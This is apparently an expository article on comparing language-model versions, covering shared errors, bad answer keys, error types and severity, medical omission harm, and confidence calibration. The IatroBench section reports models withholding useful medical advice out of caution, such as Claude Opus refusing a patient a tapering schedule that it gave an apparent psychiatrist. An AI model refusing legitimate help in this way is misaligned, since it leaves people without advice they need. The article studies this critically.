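Other results from 2026 confirm that models often make the same mistakes, but don't clearly show that the problem grows with ability. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The strongest models also clustered together regardless of who made them, but the clustering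 was based on raw agreement, and accurate models often agree simply because they are right.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answers as each of the two weaker Claude models clearly more often than chance would predict, but the result was not clear for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 had only 12 shared failures, too few to show whether the trend had stopped.

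### Bad answer keys and tempting options

Models may make similar mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests this after finding that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions about future events. However, Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. A high correlation may therefore mostly reflect how hard the events were to predict.

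Flawed answer keys are a more serious problem for the claim that better models are more alike. If a benchmark's reference answer is wrong, two models that both know the right answer appear to share a mistake. As models make fewer real errors, bad keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 103 image models on a set of difficult pictures. For the five most accurate models, between 42% and 48% of the apparent errors were on pictures flagged as having a wrong label. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts separated real errors from grading mistakes and defective problems. The paper concluded that the best models have nearly solved the leading benchmarks.

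A small share of wrong labels could produce a correlation as high as the one on RewardBench. Suppose two judges independently choose the worse response in 3.3% of pairs, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Both judges would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.56. With the same wrong labels, two judges with independent errors who appeared to be 66% accurate would have a correlation of only about 0.03.

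Hossain and colleagues tested for label errors by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used the small models, which make so many real errors that a few bad labels have little effect. Bad labels are a less convincing explanation for the safety dataset, where the three leading models averaged 71%. By the same calculation, about a quarter of its labels would have to be wrong, which is a lot, though people may well disagree about which of two responses is safer.

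Tempting wrong options could also make better models look more alike. A weak model may guess among all the wrong options, while a stronger one may rule out the obviously wrong ones and pick the one that is nearly right. If two models each pick the same tempting option in 80% of their errors and split the rest evenly between two others, they will give the same answer on about 66% of the questions they both get wrong, even if their choices are otherwise independent. *ADAGE* (2026), which tested 14 models on analogies in several languages, found that wrong options resembling the right answer attracted more errors than random ones, and that the gap grew with ability. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, there was almost no gap.

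Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to correct for tempting wrong options. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match. On average across ten benchmarks, pairs still failed together more often than expected. But they calculated how often both models should fail from each model's overall accuracy, so questions that are hard for every model could explain some of the excess.

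Models still share some mistakes when they have no options to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The models' errors tended to go in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65, and the result was similar after the researchers allowed for a general tendency linked to the size of the true number. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those changed the average error by only about 5%. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, which suggests the cause is something most models have in common.

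Models may make the same mistake because they follow the same convention. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same answer to six of 198 science questions and were marked wrong. Two of those answers were right, but the grader didn't recognise their format. On another question, all four gave the energy of a chemical reaction per mole, as chemists usually do, while the reference answer was per gram.

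There is strong evidence that models share mistakes, but weaker evidence that they share more of them as they become more capable. Errors in the answer key probably don't explain much of the trend among older models, which missed far more questions, but tempting wrong options might. Among the best current models, errors in the answer key could account for a large part of the correlation. The cause matters less to someone who needs a reliable checker, unless the answer marked wrong is actually right.

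An evaluator comparing two versions can start checking the answer key with the questions on which both gave the same "wrong" answer. On 134 of 1,500 questions about images in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), every model with a readable answer chose the same option, which was not the one in the key. These questions are only candidates for correction, because the models also tended to share real errors. If 30 of the 72 matching answers in the example turned out to be right, both versions' accuracy would rise to 83% and kappa would fall from 0.50 to 0.43, but there would still be 80 negative flips.

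## What kind of errors they are and how serious

The two versions in the example make 200 errors each. Even if every reference answer is right, a company deciding whether to upgrade still has to find out what kinds of errors each version makes and how much harm they could do. If the new version mostly misreads instructions, clearer prompts might fix many of its errors, but they would do little for a version that gets facts wrong.

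### Sorting errors into types

Benchmarks often group questions by topic, but the topic doesn't show why a model got a question wrong. A wrong answer to a question on differential equations may come from an arithmetic slip, a misread question or the wrong format, and someone has to read the answer to find out which.

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, had a language model do the reading. Their method, ErrorMap, works as follows:

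1. The model doing the analysis receives a question, a wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models.
2. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and writes a short label for the first major error.
3. It reads the labels in batches, proposes up to 25 categories, and revises them after each batch.
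4. It assigns every label to one category. Repeating steps 3 and 4 within a category produces subcategories.

In one case, a Gemini model had to find all triples of positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2001. It found all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1 but gave only one as its final answer. ErrorMap labelled this error "Incomplete solution set".

Applying the method to about 7,000 errors by 83 models on 35 datasets produced ErrorAtlas, a fixed list of 17 categories that other evaluators can reuse. The largest category was leaving out something the task required (15.6% of the errors), followed by misunderstanding the task (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%). Formatting errors made up 7.7%, and some would disappear under looser scoring. Factual errors made up only 5.7%.

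The share of each type of error depends on the benchmark. On three hard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, 35% of the errors were faulty logic and 8% were omissions. The shares also depend on how detailed the reference answers are. When a user asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient, but its answer counted as a failure because it left out the 13 inactive ones.

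A second model checked ErrorMap's categories by choosing between the one assigned to an error and another picked at random. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. ErrorMap's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro also roughly matched the proportions that the benchmark's creators had found by hand.

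In a harder test, the researchers reworded the instructions for the first stage and compared the labels. They read 100 cases themselves and found that the new label named a different error in 25. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. If a model writes that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, the error could reasonably be labeled as a wrong fact or as confusion between the roles of two molecules.

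Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest using ErrorMap to find out what changed between versions. Their example compares Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 4.8% higher on average and made noticeably fewer errors of calculation and incomplete reasoning. But these are two sizes of the same generation, not successive versions, and a more accurate model should make fewer errors of most kinds. If two versions have equal accuracy, some error categories can shrink only if others grow by the same total.

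Small shifts between categories are weak evidence of a change. Suppose 30 of the old version's 200 errors were omissions, compared with 44 of the new version's 200. Even with perfect labels, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. An evaluator can estimate how much variation the labelling adds by labelling the old version's errors twice, with differently worded instructions.

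Knowing what types of errors a model makes can show which remedies are worth trying. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had a language model look for problems with the medicines of 277 patients in north-west England. It flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, but its full output was right for only 46.9% of the 277. The researchers sorted 178 failures by cause, and only 25 were factual errors. In 51 cases the model was too confident about an uncertain situation, and in 49 it applied a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient. Some other failures came from not knowing how British doctors prescribe. For example, the model flagged two strengths of the same blood pressure drug as a duplicate, although the patient needed both to make up the intended dose. Giving the model a drug database would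 probably have prevented only a small share of these failures.

### What the errors cost

Normand and colleagues also had a clinician judge how much harm each failure would have done if someone had followed the advice without checking it. The clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. In one failure, which could have caused severe harm, the model recommended stopping a heart drug at once without recognising why the patient was taking it. Only one clinician made these ratings, so it is unclear how far another would have agreed.

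A more reliable procedure starts with a rubric that describes each level of severity and gives examples. At least two raters apply it without knowing which version wrote each answer, and the evaluator measures how well they agree. Counting the errors at each level is more useful than averaging their severity, because different users can decide how much weight to give each level.

Suppose raters sort each version's 200 errors into three levels, which cost 1, 10 and 100 units per error:

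| Severity | Cost per error | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 150 errors | 170 errors |
| Moderate | 10 | 45 errors | 10 errors |
| Serious | 100 | 5 errors | 20 errors |
| **Total cost** | | **1,100** | **2,270** |

Both versions are 80% accurate, but the new version's errors are about twice as serious. Over 1,000 questions, the expected cost is 1.10 units per question for the old version and 2.27 for the new one.

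This ranking depends on the weight given to each kind of error. If a serious error had a weight of only 22, both versions would have a weighted total of 710. Below 22, the new version would have the lower total, because it makes 35 fewer moderate errors. A hospital and a firm that drafts internal memos could reasonably choose different versions based on the same error counts.

The total cost is also unreliable when it depends on rare, serious errors. If the new version averages 20 serious errors per 1,000 questions, another test of the same size would usually find between about 11 and 29. At 100 units per serious error, that variation alone could move the total cost by 900 units in either direction. Comparing costs may therefore require a much larger test than comparing accuracies.

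Averaging the cost over the errors alone creates a different problem, because the average can fall when the model gets worse. The average is 5.50 units per error for the old version and 11.35 for the new one. If the new version made another 300 trivial errors, its average would fall to 5.14, below the old version's, even though its accuracy would drop to 50% and its total cost would rise to 2,570.

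Researchers had already used averages of this kind for image classifiers. In 2020, Bertinetto and colleagues measured the severity of a mistake by the distance between the right and wrong labels in a tree of categories. Confusing two breeds of dog was therefore a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a lorry. They found that classifiers had become much more accurate over the years, but their remaining mistakes were about as severe by this measure as before. Distance in a tree is only a rough measure of harm, because mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible relative would count as a small error.

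### A slope for the most serious errors

One way to describe severity without choosing weights for different errors is to measure how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse. Wang (2026) did this in *ERRORQUAKE* for 21 open-weight models on factual questions in eight subjects. Two other models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an invented court case presented as real scores 4.

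The formula comes from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀(number of errors with severity *m* or more) = *a* − *b* × *m*.

The constant *a* depends on how many errors there are, and *b* is the slope. If *b* is 1, the number of errors falls to a tenth with each additional point of severity. If *b* is 0.6, it falls only to about a quarter. A smaller slope therefore means that serious errors make up a larger share. To estimate the slope, Wang uses only errors at or above a cutoff:

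*b* = 0.434 / (average severity of those errors − cutoff + 0.25).

The 0.434 converts natural logarithms to base 10, and the 0.25 is half a step on the scale. With a cutoff of 2.5, an average severity of 2.7 gives a slope of 0.96, and an average of 2.9 gives 0.67.

The 21 models form 210 pairs. The main result, based on human scoring, is that 85 of these pairs had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes, meaning that the slopes' 95% margins of error didn't overlap. With scores from the model judges, the count was 31, roughly a quarter of the approximately 119 pairs whose published error rates were close enough to qualify.

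The figure of 85 is hard to check. Wang refers to human scoring of 186,521 answers but doesn't say who scored them or how. The paper does describe a smaller human study, in which three raters agreed well, but it covered only 519 answers from 15 of the models. About 35 answers per model is too few to estimate a slope precisely. The number of questions is also unclear. The benchmark is supposed to have 10,000, but eight subjects with five difficulty levels and 100 questions per level make 4,000, and some of the published checks used a 4,000-question version.

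A more basic problem with the 31 pairs is that the procedure picks a separate cutoff for each model, ranging from 0.5 to 3. In the published results, only three of the pairs shared a cutoff. The paper's main example is DeepSeek V3.2 and Ministral 14B, which had almost the same error rate. Their slopes in the full results were 0.60 and 0.99, but DeepSeek's slope describes all its errors, while Ministral's describes only those scored 2.5 or higher. When errors scored 3 or higher are counted directly, both models have practically the same rate, about 4,260 per million questions.

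The study includes one small version update, from DeepSeek V3.1 to V3.2. With separate cutoffs, the two versions had slopes of 0.94 and 0.60 and would count among the 31 pairs. With a shared cutoff, the slopes differed by 0.006, which was not significant (*p* = 0.87).

The cutoff also reverses a finding about model size. With a separate cutoff for each model, larger models tended to have smaller slopes, with a correlation of −0.56 across 14 models. With a cutoff of 1.5 for every model, the correlation was +0.84. Wang argues that both results are real because they describe different parts of the scale. In the direct counts, two of the smallest models had by far the highest rates of serious errors.

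Several checks with pass marks set in advance also failed. One tested whether small errors on easy questions could predict the number of serious errors on hard ones. The correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.44, below the required 0.75, and only 19% of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count. Another check merged the nine levels of the scale into seven or five. This changed the ranking of the models greatly, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.16 against a pass mark of 0.85.

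The ranking therefore depends on half-point distinctions that the judges did not make reliably. In a manual check of 340 answers that the judges had scored 2, a third deserved 0 or 0.5.

The broader claim, that models with similar error rates can differ in how serious their errors are, has better support than the slopes. When all models shared a cutoff, 22 to 38 pairs still differed at cutoffs from 1.5 to 2.5, but only two did at a cutoff of 3. Counting the answers scored 3 or higher, without using slopes, separated 58 pairs. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next both got about 60% of the questions wrong, but Llama made three times as many serious errors. The paper describes order-of-magnitude differences between models of equal accuracy, but the largest difference in its table is about 3.5-fold.

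For comparing two versions, then, a count of errors above a fixed level is safer than a slope, and it is easier to explain.

The study also links severity to error type. Fabrications made up 39% of the most severe errors and none of the mildest. However, the rubric reserves its top scores for fabrication, so this result partly follows from the definition of severity.

### Harm from what a model leaves out

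A reply to someone with chest pain could contain no false statement and still fail to tell them to call an ambulance. A severity scale for false statements would not count this error, and a reader might not notice it either.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures harm from both omission and commission. It is based on 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, with details changed to protect the patients. Three physicians rated 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, each on a scale from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Ratings of 1 and 9 mark severe errors, 2 and 8 moderate ones, and 3 and 7 mild ones. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

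In one case, a patient had reacted dangerously to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro made an error of commission by recommending that the next infusion go ahead, more slowly and with protective medication. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that infusion and urgently referring the patient to an allergist.

An expanded 2026 version of the benchmark covers 20 language models and four medical tools that search reference sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

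These figures assume that a doctor follows the advice exactly and adds nothing. The grading program also often counted an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it. Prompts that asked for complete recommendations improved the scores of general-purpose models, so some omissions depend on how the user words the request. An update that makes answers shorter could therefore cause more omissions without any loss of medical knowledge.

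To get a single score, Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because the ranking of the models stayed stable under them, not because of evidence that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one. With these weights, the old version in the earlier table would score 630 and the new one 730, where lower is better. The old version would still do better, but by much less than before.

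A developer can reduce one kind of harm at the expense of the other. If training penalises dangerous statements heavily and unhelpful refusals hardly at all, a model will score best by refusing. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, tested six models on 60 medical scenarios, nearly all written so that caution would conflict with useful advice. Claude Opus 4.6 graded a sample of the answers, including its own:

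| Model | Omission harm (0 to 4) | Commission harm (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

When empty answers are excluded, GPT-5.2 did less harm than Mistral Large both by what it said and by what it left out, with an omission score of 0.64. The trade-off between the two models appears only when empty answers are counted, because 18 of GPT-5.2's 125 answers were empty and each received the worst possible omission score. An empty answer is still useless to a patient, but nearly all the empty answers in the main experiment came from hitting the limit on response length, which is easier to fix than excessive caution.

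Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Pro better illustrate why both scores matter. They were almost tied on omissions, but Mistral Large's statements caused more than twice as much harm.

Putting the same problem to a model in two ways gives stronger evidence that caution causes omissions. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left, can't find a doctor to prescribe more, and asks how to taper off safely. In all five tries, Claude Opus refused to give a tapering schedule, although it warned about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription. When the request appeared to come from the patient's psychiatrist, it gave a schedule every time.

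The scenarios came with checklists of important actions, and Gringras had marked some of these actions in advance as likely to conflict with safety training. Across five models and eight pairs of scenarios, answers to patients covered 68.9% of the marked actions, compared with 82.0% for answers to doctors. Coverage of the other actions was nearly the same, at 71.2% for patients and 72.9% for doctors. The patient and doctor versions also differed in tone and some clinical details, so the asker's apparent profession may not explain the whole gap.

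These scores depend heavily on the grader. Claude Opus found at least some omission harm in 551 answers, but a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave 477 of them a score of zero. Two physicians who graded 100 answers with Gemini's rubric agreed with Gemini at least about as well as with each other. Gringras blames the gap between the judges on that rubric, which is lenient towards refusals that refer the patient to other help. Comparing versions requires the same grader and rubric for both, just as it requires the same answer-extraction filters.

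An overly cautious model can also recommend unnecessary care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five older models with ten physicians on three decisions: whether a patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed a test or referral. They counted missed care as "harm" and unnecessary care as "overburden". Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording the patient descriptions often increased the rate further.

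Qwen2.5-32B was right on 89.9% of decisions and Llama 3.3 70B on 89.7%, but Cohen's kappa with the physicians' majority decisions was 0.69 for Qwen and 0.52 for Llama. A gap like this can arise when one model leans towards the more common answer. Suppose 85 of 100 patients need a visit. One model misses five of them and calls in five people who could have stayed at home. Another misses nobody but calls in ten people unnecessarily. Both are 90% accurate, but kappa is 0.61 for the first and 0.46 for the second. The second model is still the better choice if missing a patient who needs care is worse than an unnecessary visit.

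## Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A serious error may do no harm if the model gives the answer a low confidence score and someone checks it before it is used. Two versions with the same accuracy can differ in how often they give low scores to their wrong answers, and in how often they decline to answer instead of guessing.

### Where the confidence score comes from

Confidence can be measured from the probability the model gave each token of its answer. Researchers usually average the logarithms of these probabilities, so that a long answer doesn't score low just for being long. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses this method but calls it a measure of fluency, because it partly reflects how predictable the wording is. A right answer that could be worded in many ways may therefore get a low score. Some companies also don't provide token probabilities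 for their commercial models.

Models asked to state their confidence as a percentage tend to repeat a few round numbers. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which over 75% of the confidences stated on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative results.

Evaluators can also ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. This takes more compute, and it doesn't reveal errors that the model repeats each time. If a model gives the same wrong date ten times out of ten, the agreement is 100%.

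Different ways of asking a model how confident it is can give conflicting results. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 mini for its confidence on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Its stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. But when the model was asked which of two problems it was more likely to solve, it chose correctly 75% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stated confidence did better, at 67% against 47% for choosing between two questions.

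Both versions need the same source of confidence and the same prompt. Otherwise, the new version's confidence could seem worse at separating right answers from wrong ones only because the evaluator measured it differently.

### Withholding the 200 least confident answers

Suppose two versions of a model each get 800 of 1,000 questions right, and a company uses one of them. It withholds the 200 answers with the lowest confidence and has a person handle those questions. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, about 40 of the withheld answers would be wrong, and accuracy on the other 800 would still be 80%.

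Version A's 200 least confident answers include 120 of its errors. That leaves 80 errors among the other 800 answers, so accuracy on those is 90%. Version B's 200 least confident answers include only 60 of its errors, which leaves 140 among the other 800 and an accuracy of 82.5%. Withholding version B's answers also wastes more of the person's time, because 140 of the withheld answers were right, compared with 80 of version A's.

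A risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off for every possible cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions for which the company uses the model's answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. At full coverage, both versions have a risk of 20%. At 80% coverage, the risk is 10% for version A and 17.5% for version B. Two curves can cross, so a version that does better when the company withholds 5% of answers may do worse when it withholds 40%. The most useful comparison is at the coverage the company plans to use.

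### Well calibrated but useless

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. To measure expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The result can depend on the boundaries between groups.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

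The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The table adds two more versions that are also 80% accurate:

| Version | Confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC | Accuracy after withholding 200 |
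|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% on 200 answers, 90% on 800 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.75 | 90% |
| B | 70% on 200 answers, 82.5% on 800 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.56 | 82.5% |
| C | 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 80% |
| D | 99% on wrong answers, 100% on right ones | 0.198 | 0.196 | 1.00 | 100% |

Version C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to check. Version D has the worst calibration error and Brier score in the table, yet the company could use its confidence to withhold every wrong answer. Version D is adapted from an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026).

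Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor discrimination. Anyone with a record of version D's past answers could see that those given 99% confidence were always wrong, and treat that score as 0%. Relabelling scores would not help with version C. Steyvers and colleagues tested a similar correction when they trained GPT-4.1 mini to state its confidence. Training it to report how often its repeated answers agreed made it overconfident. Converting agreement to observed accuracy before training lowered the calibration error by 0.27 and left AUC about the same.

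Calibration matters when software acts on the confidence number. A rule to withhold any answer with less than 75% confidence would withhold 200 answers from version A or B but none from version C or D. A company that moved from version A to version D without changing the rule would no longer withhold any answers, even though version D ranks its answers better. After an update, the cut-off should be reset using answers from the new version.

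Overall calibration can also hide overconfidence on one kind of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), GPT-4.1 nano decided whether invented patients had an Alzheimer-type disorder or cognitive problems caused by depression. The model was underconfident overall, with 78% average confidence and 93.5% accuracy. But on moderately clear Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, though its confidence averaged 73%. Those nine trials came from just three cases, each presented in three formats.

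### Which measures depend on accuracy

A model's calibration error can fall even when its confidence doesn't change. If a model always states 95% confidence, its calibration error is 0.15 at 80% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%. The Brier score and the risk–coverage curve also depend on accuracy. A model with the same well-calibrated confidence on every answer has a Brier score of 0.16 at 80% accuracy and about 0.05 at 95%, and the error rate on a risk–coverage curve at full coverage is the model's overall error rate. When two versions have equal accuracy on the same questions, these effects of accuracy are the same for both, so the measures are much easier to compare.

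AUC doesn't depend directly on the number of errors, but it does depend on how hard the task is for the model. On an easy task, the evidence is clear for most items and errors tend to occur on the few where it is weak, so confidence can more easily separate right answers from wrong ones.

Psychologists separate these two abilities with signal detection theory, which began as a way to study how well people detect faint signals. Suppose a model has to decide whether sentences are positive or negative. It calls 80% of the positive sentences positive, which is its hit rate, and 20% of the negative ones positive, which is its false alarm rate. Its sensitivity is

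*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate) = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68,

where *z* converts a proportion to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. Meta-*d′* is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce confidence ratings like the model's. If meta-*d′* is 1.26, its ratio to *d′* is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information that was available for the decision.

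Servajean and Servajean used this method on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether they were missing a "the". They did at least 10,000 trials per task and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models' confidence ratings helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but didn't reflect all the available information.

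Across models and tasks, AUC had a correlation of 0.9 with *d′*. GPT-5's AUC differed between tasks even though its ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* did not clearly change. In one comparison across both models and tasks, AUC and the ratio gave opposite rankings. But they mostly agreed when different models did the same task, so AUC is probably good enough for comparing two versions with equal accuracy on the same test.

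AUC becomes unreliable when a model makes few errors. In Nazzal's study, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano both had 94.4% accuracy, with AUCs of 0.919 and 0.873. Each made only about six errors, and with so few, a single error can change the AUC by up to 0.17. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so it had no AUC.

### How much four models' confidence reveals

Meta-*d′* is designed for choices between two options, so it doesn't fit questions with open-ended answers. Forcing it onto them pushes the ratio towards 1, Cacioli argues, whatever the quality of the confidence. Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once its confidence is known:

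information score = mutual information between correctness and confidence / entropy of correctness.

Entropy measures the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone sees the model's confidence, and mutual information measures how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The score is about 0.21 for version A, 0.01 for version B, 0 for version C and 1 for version D.

Cacioli tested four small models on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, using token probabilities as confidence. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. At a temperature of 1, the results were:

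| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Information, TriviaQA | Information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

On TriviaQA, the highest information score was about twice the lowest. Accuracy did not reliably predict this score, with a rank correlation of −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six, so four models are too few to show whether the two are related. Mistral scored lower than Gemma 2 on Natural Questions, although Cacioli describes Gemma 2 as the least informative on both sets.

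Earlier versions of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, with no exceptions. That result came largely from a scoring program that often marked right answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences. It rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Correcting the scores raised Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 points and moved its confidence from most informative to third. A further check by hand found that 18.4% of the answers the program still rejected were right, so the new figures may also change somewhat.

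These differences affect how much accuracy improves when a model withholds its less confident answers. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of the TriviaQA answers, Llama 3 Instruct's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, overtaking Gemma 2's, which rose from 62.7% to 80.1%. The information score ranked the four models in the same order as their gains from withholding, but plain AUC gave the same order.

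How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones also depended on the subject. For all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology, where Gemma 2 scored 0.079, compared with 0.275 on popular culture. An update that mostly changed which subjects a model got wrong could therefore change its AUC even if its confidence within each subject was as informative as before.

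### An update that changed only the confidence

Steyvers and colleagues changed a model's confidence while leaving its answers almost unchanged. They asked GPT-4.1 mini each training question several times and took its most common answer. They then trained the model to give that answer with a confidence equal to the accuracy of answers it had repeated about as often. Accuracy barely changed, as expected when the training answers were the model's own, right or wrong.

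| Test | Calibration error before | After | AUC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The training used other questions from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA, but none from TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, discrimination improved while calibration got worse, so evaluators need to report both. Before training, the model mostly stated confidences between 85% and 95%, although it was usually wrong on the mathematics problems.

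Training can also make calibration worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after learning to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A model can also act on low confidence by declining to answer. Suppose a new version replaces 100 of the old version's 200 wrong answers with "I don't know". Its accuracy is still 80%, but it gives half as many wrong answers. A count of negative and positive flips would miss this change, because a wrong answer and a refusal both score 0. It would also treat a right answer that became a refusal the same as one that became wrong, although the refusal usually does less harm. A comparison of versions should count right, wrong and declined answers separately.

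Scoring by accuracy favors guessing over declining to answer. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p*, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models keep making confident false statements after developers have trained them to be helpful and truthful. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

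They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold *t*. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which appears to be a slip.) A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, since it can expect to gain 0.2 points, but one with a 70% chance should decline, since it would expect to lose 0.2. Stating the threshold in the question matters, because without it a developer can't know how cautious the model should be.

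The proof that accuracy rewards guessing is simple and sound. The paper has less evidence that benchmark scoring is the main reason models still guess, since it doesn't include an experiment that trains models under different scoring rules. Some evidence suggests that models can adjust to stated risks. Servajean and Servajean had three models choose between two answers, with no option to decline, and warned them that one of the answers would be risky if wrong. GPT-5 chose that answer less readily in all three tasks. The other two models usually did the same, although some of the shifts were small.

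OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

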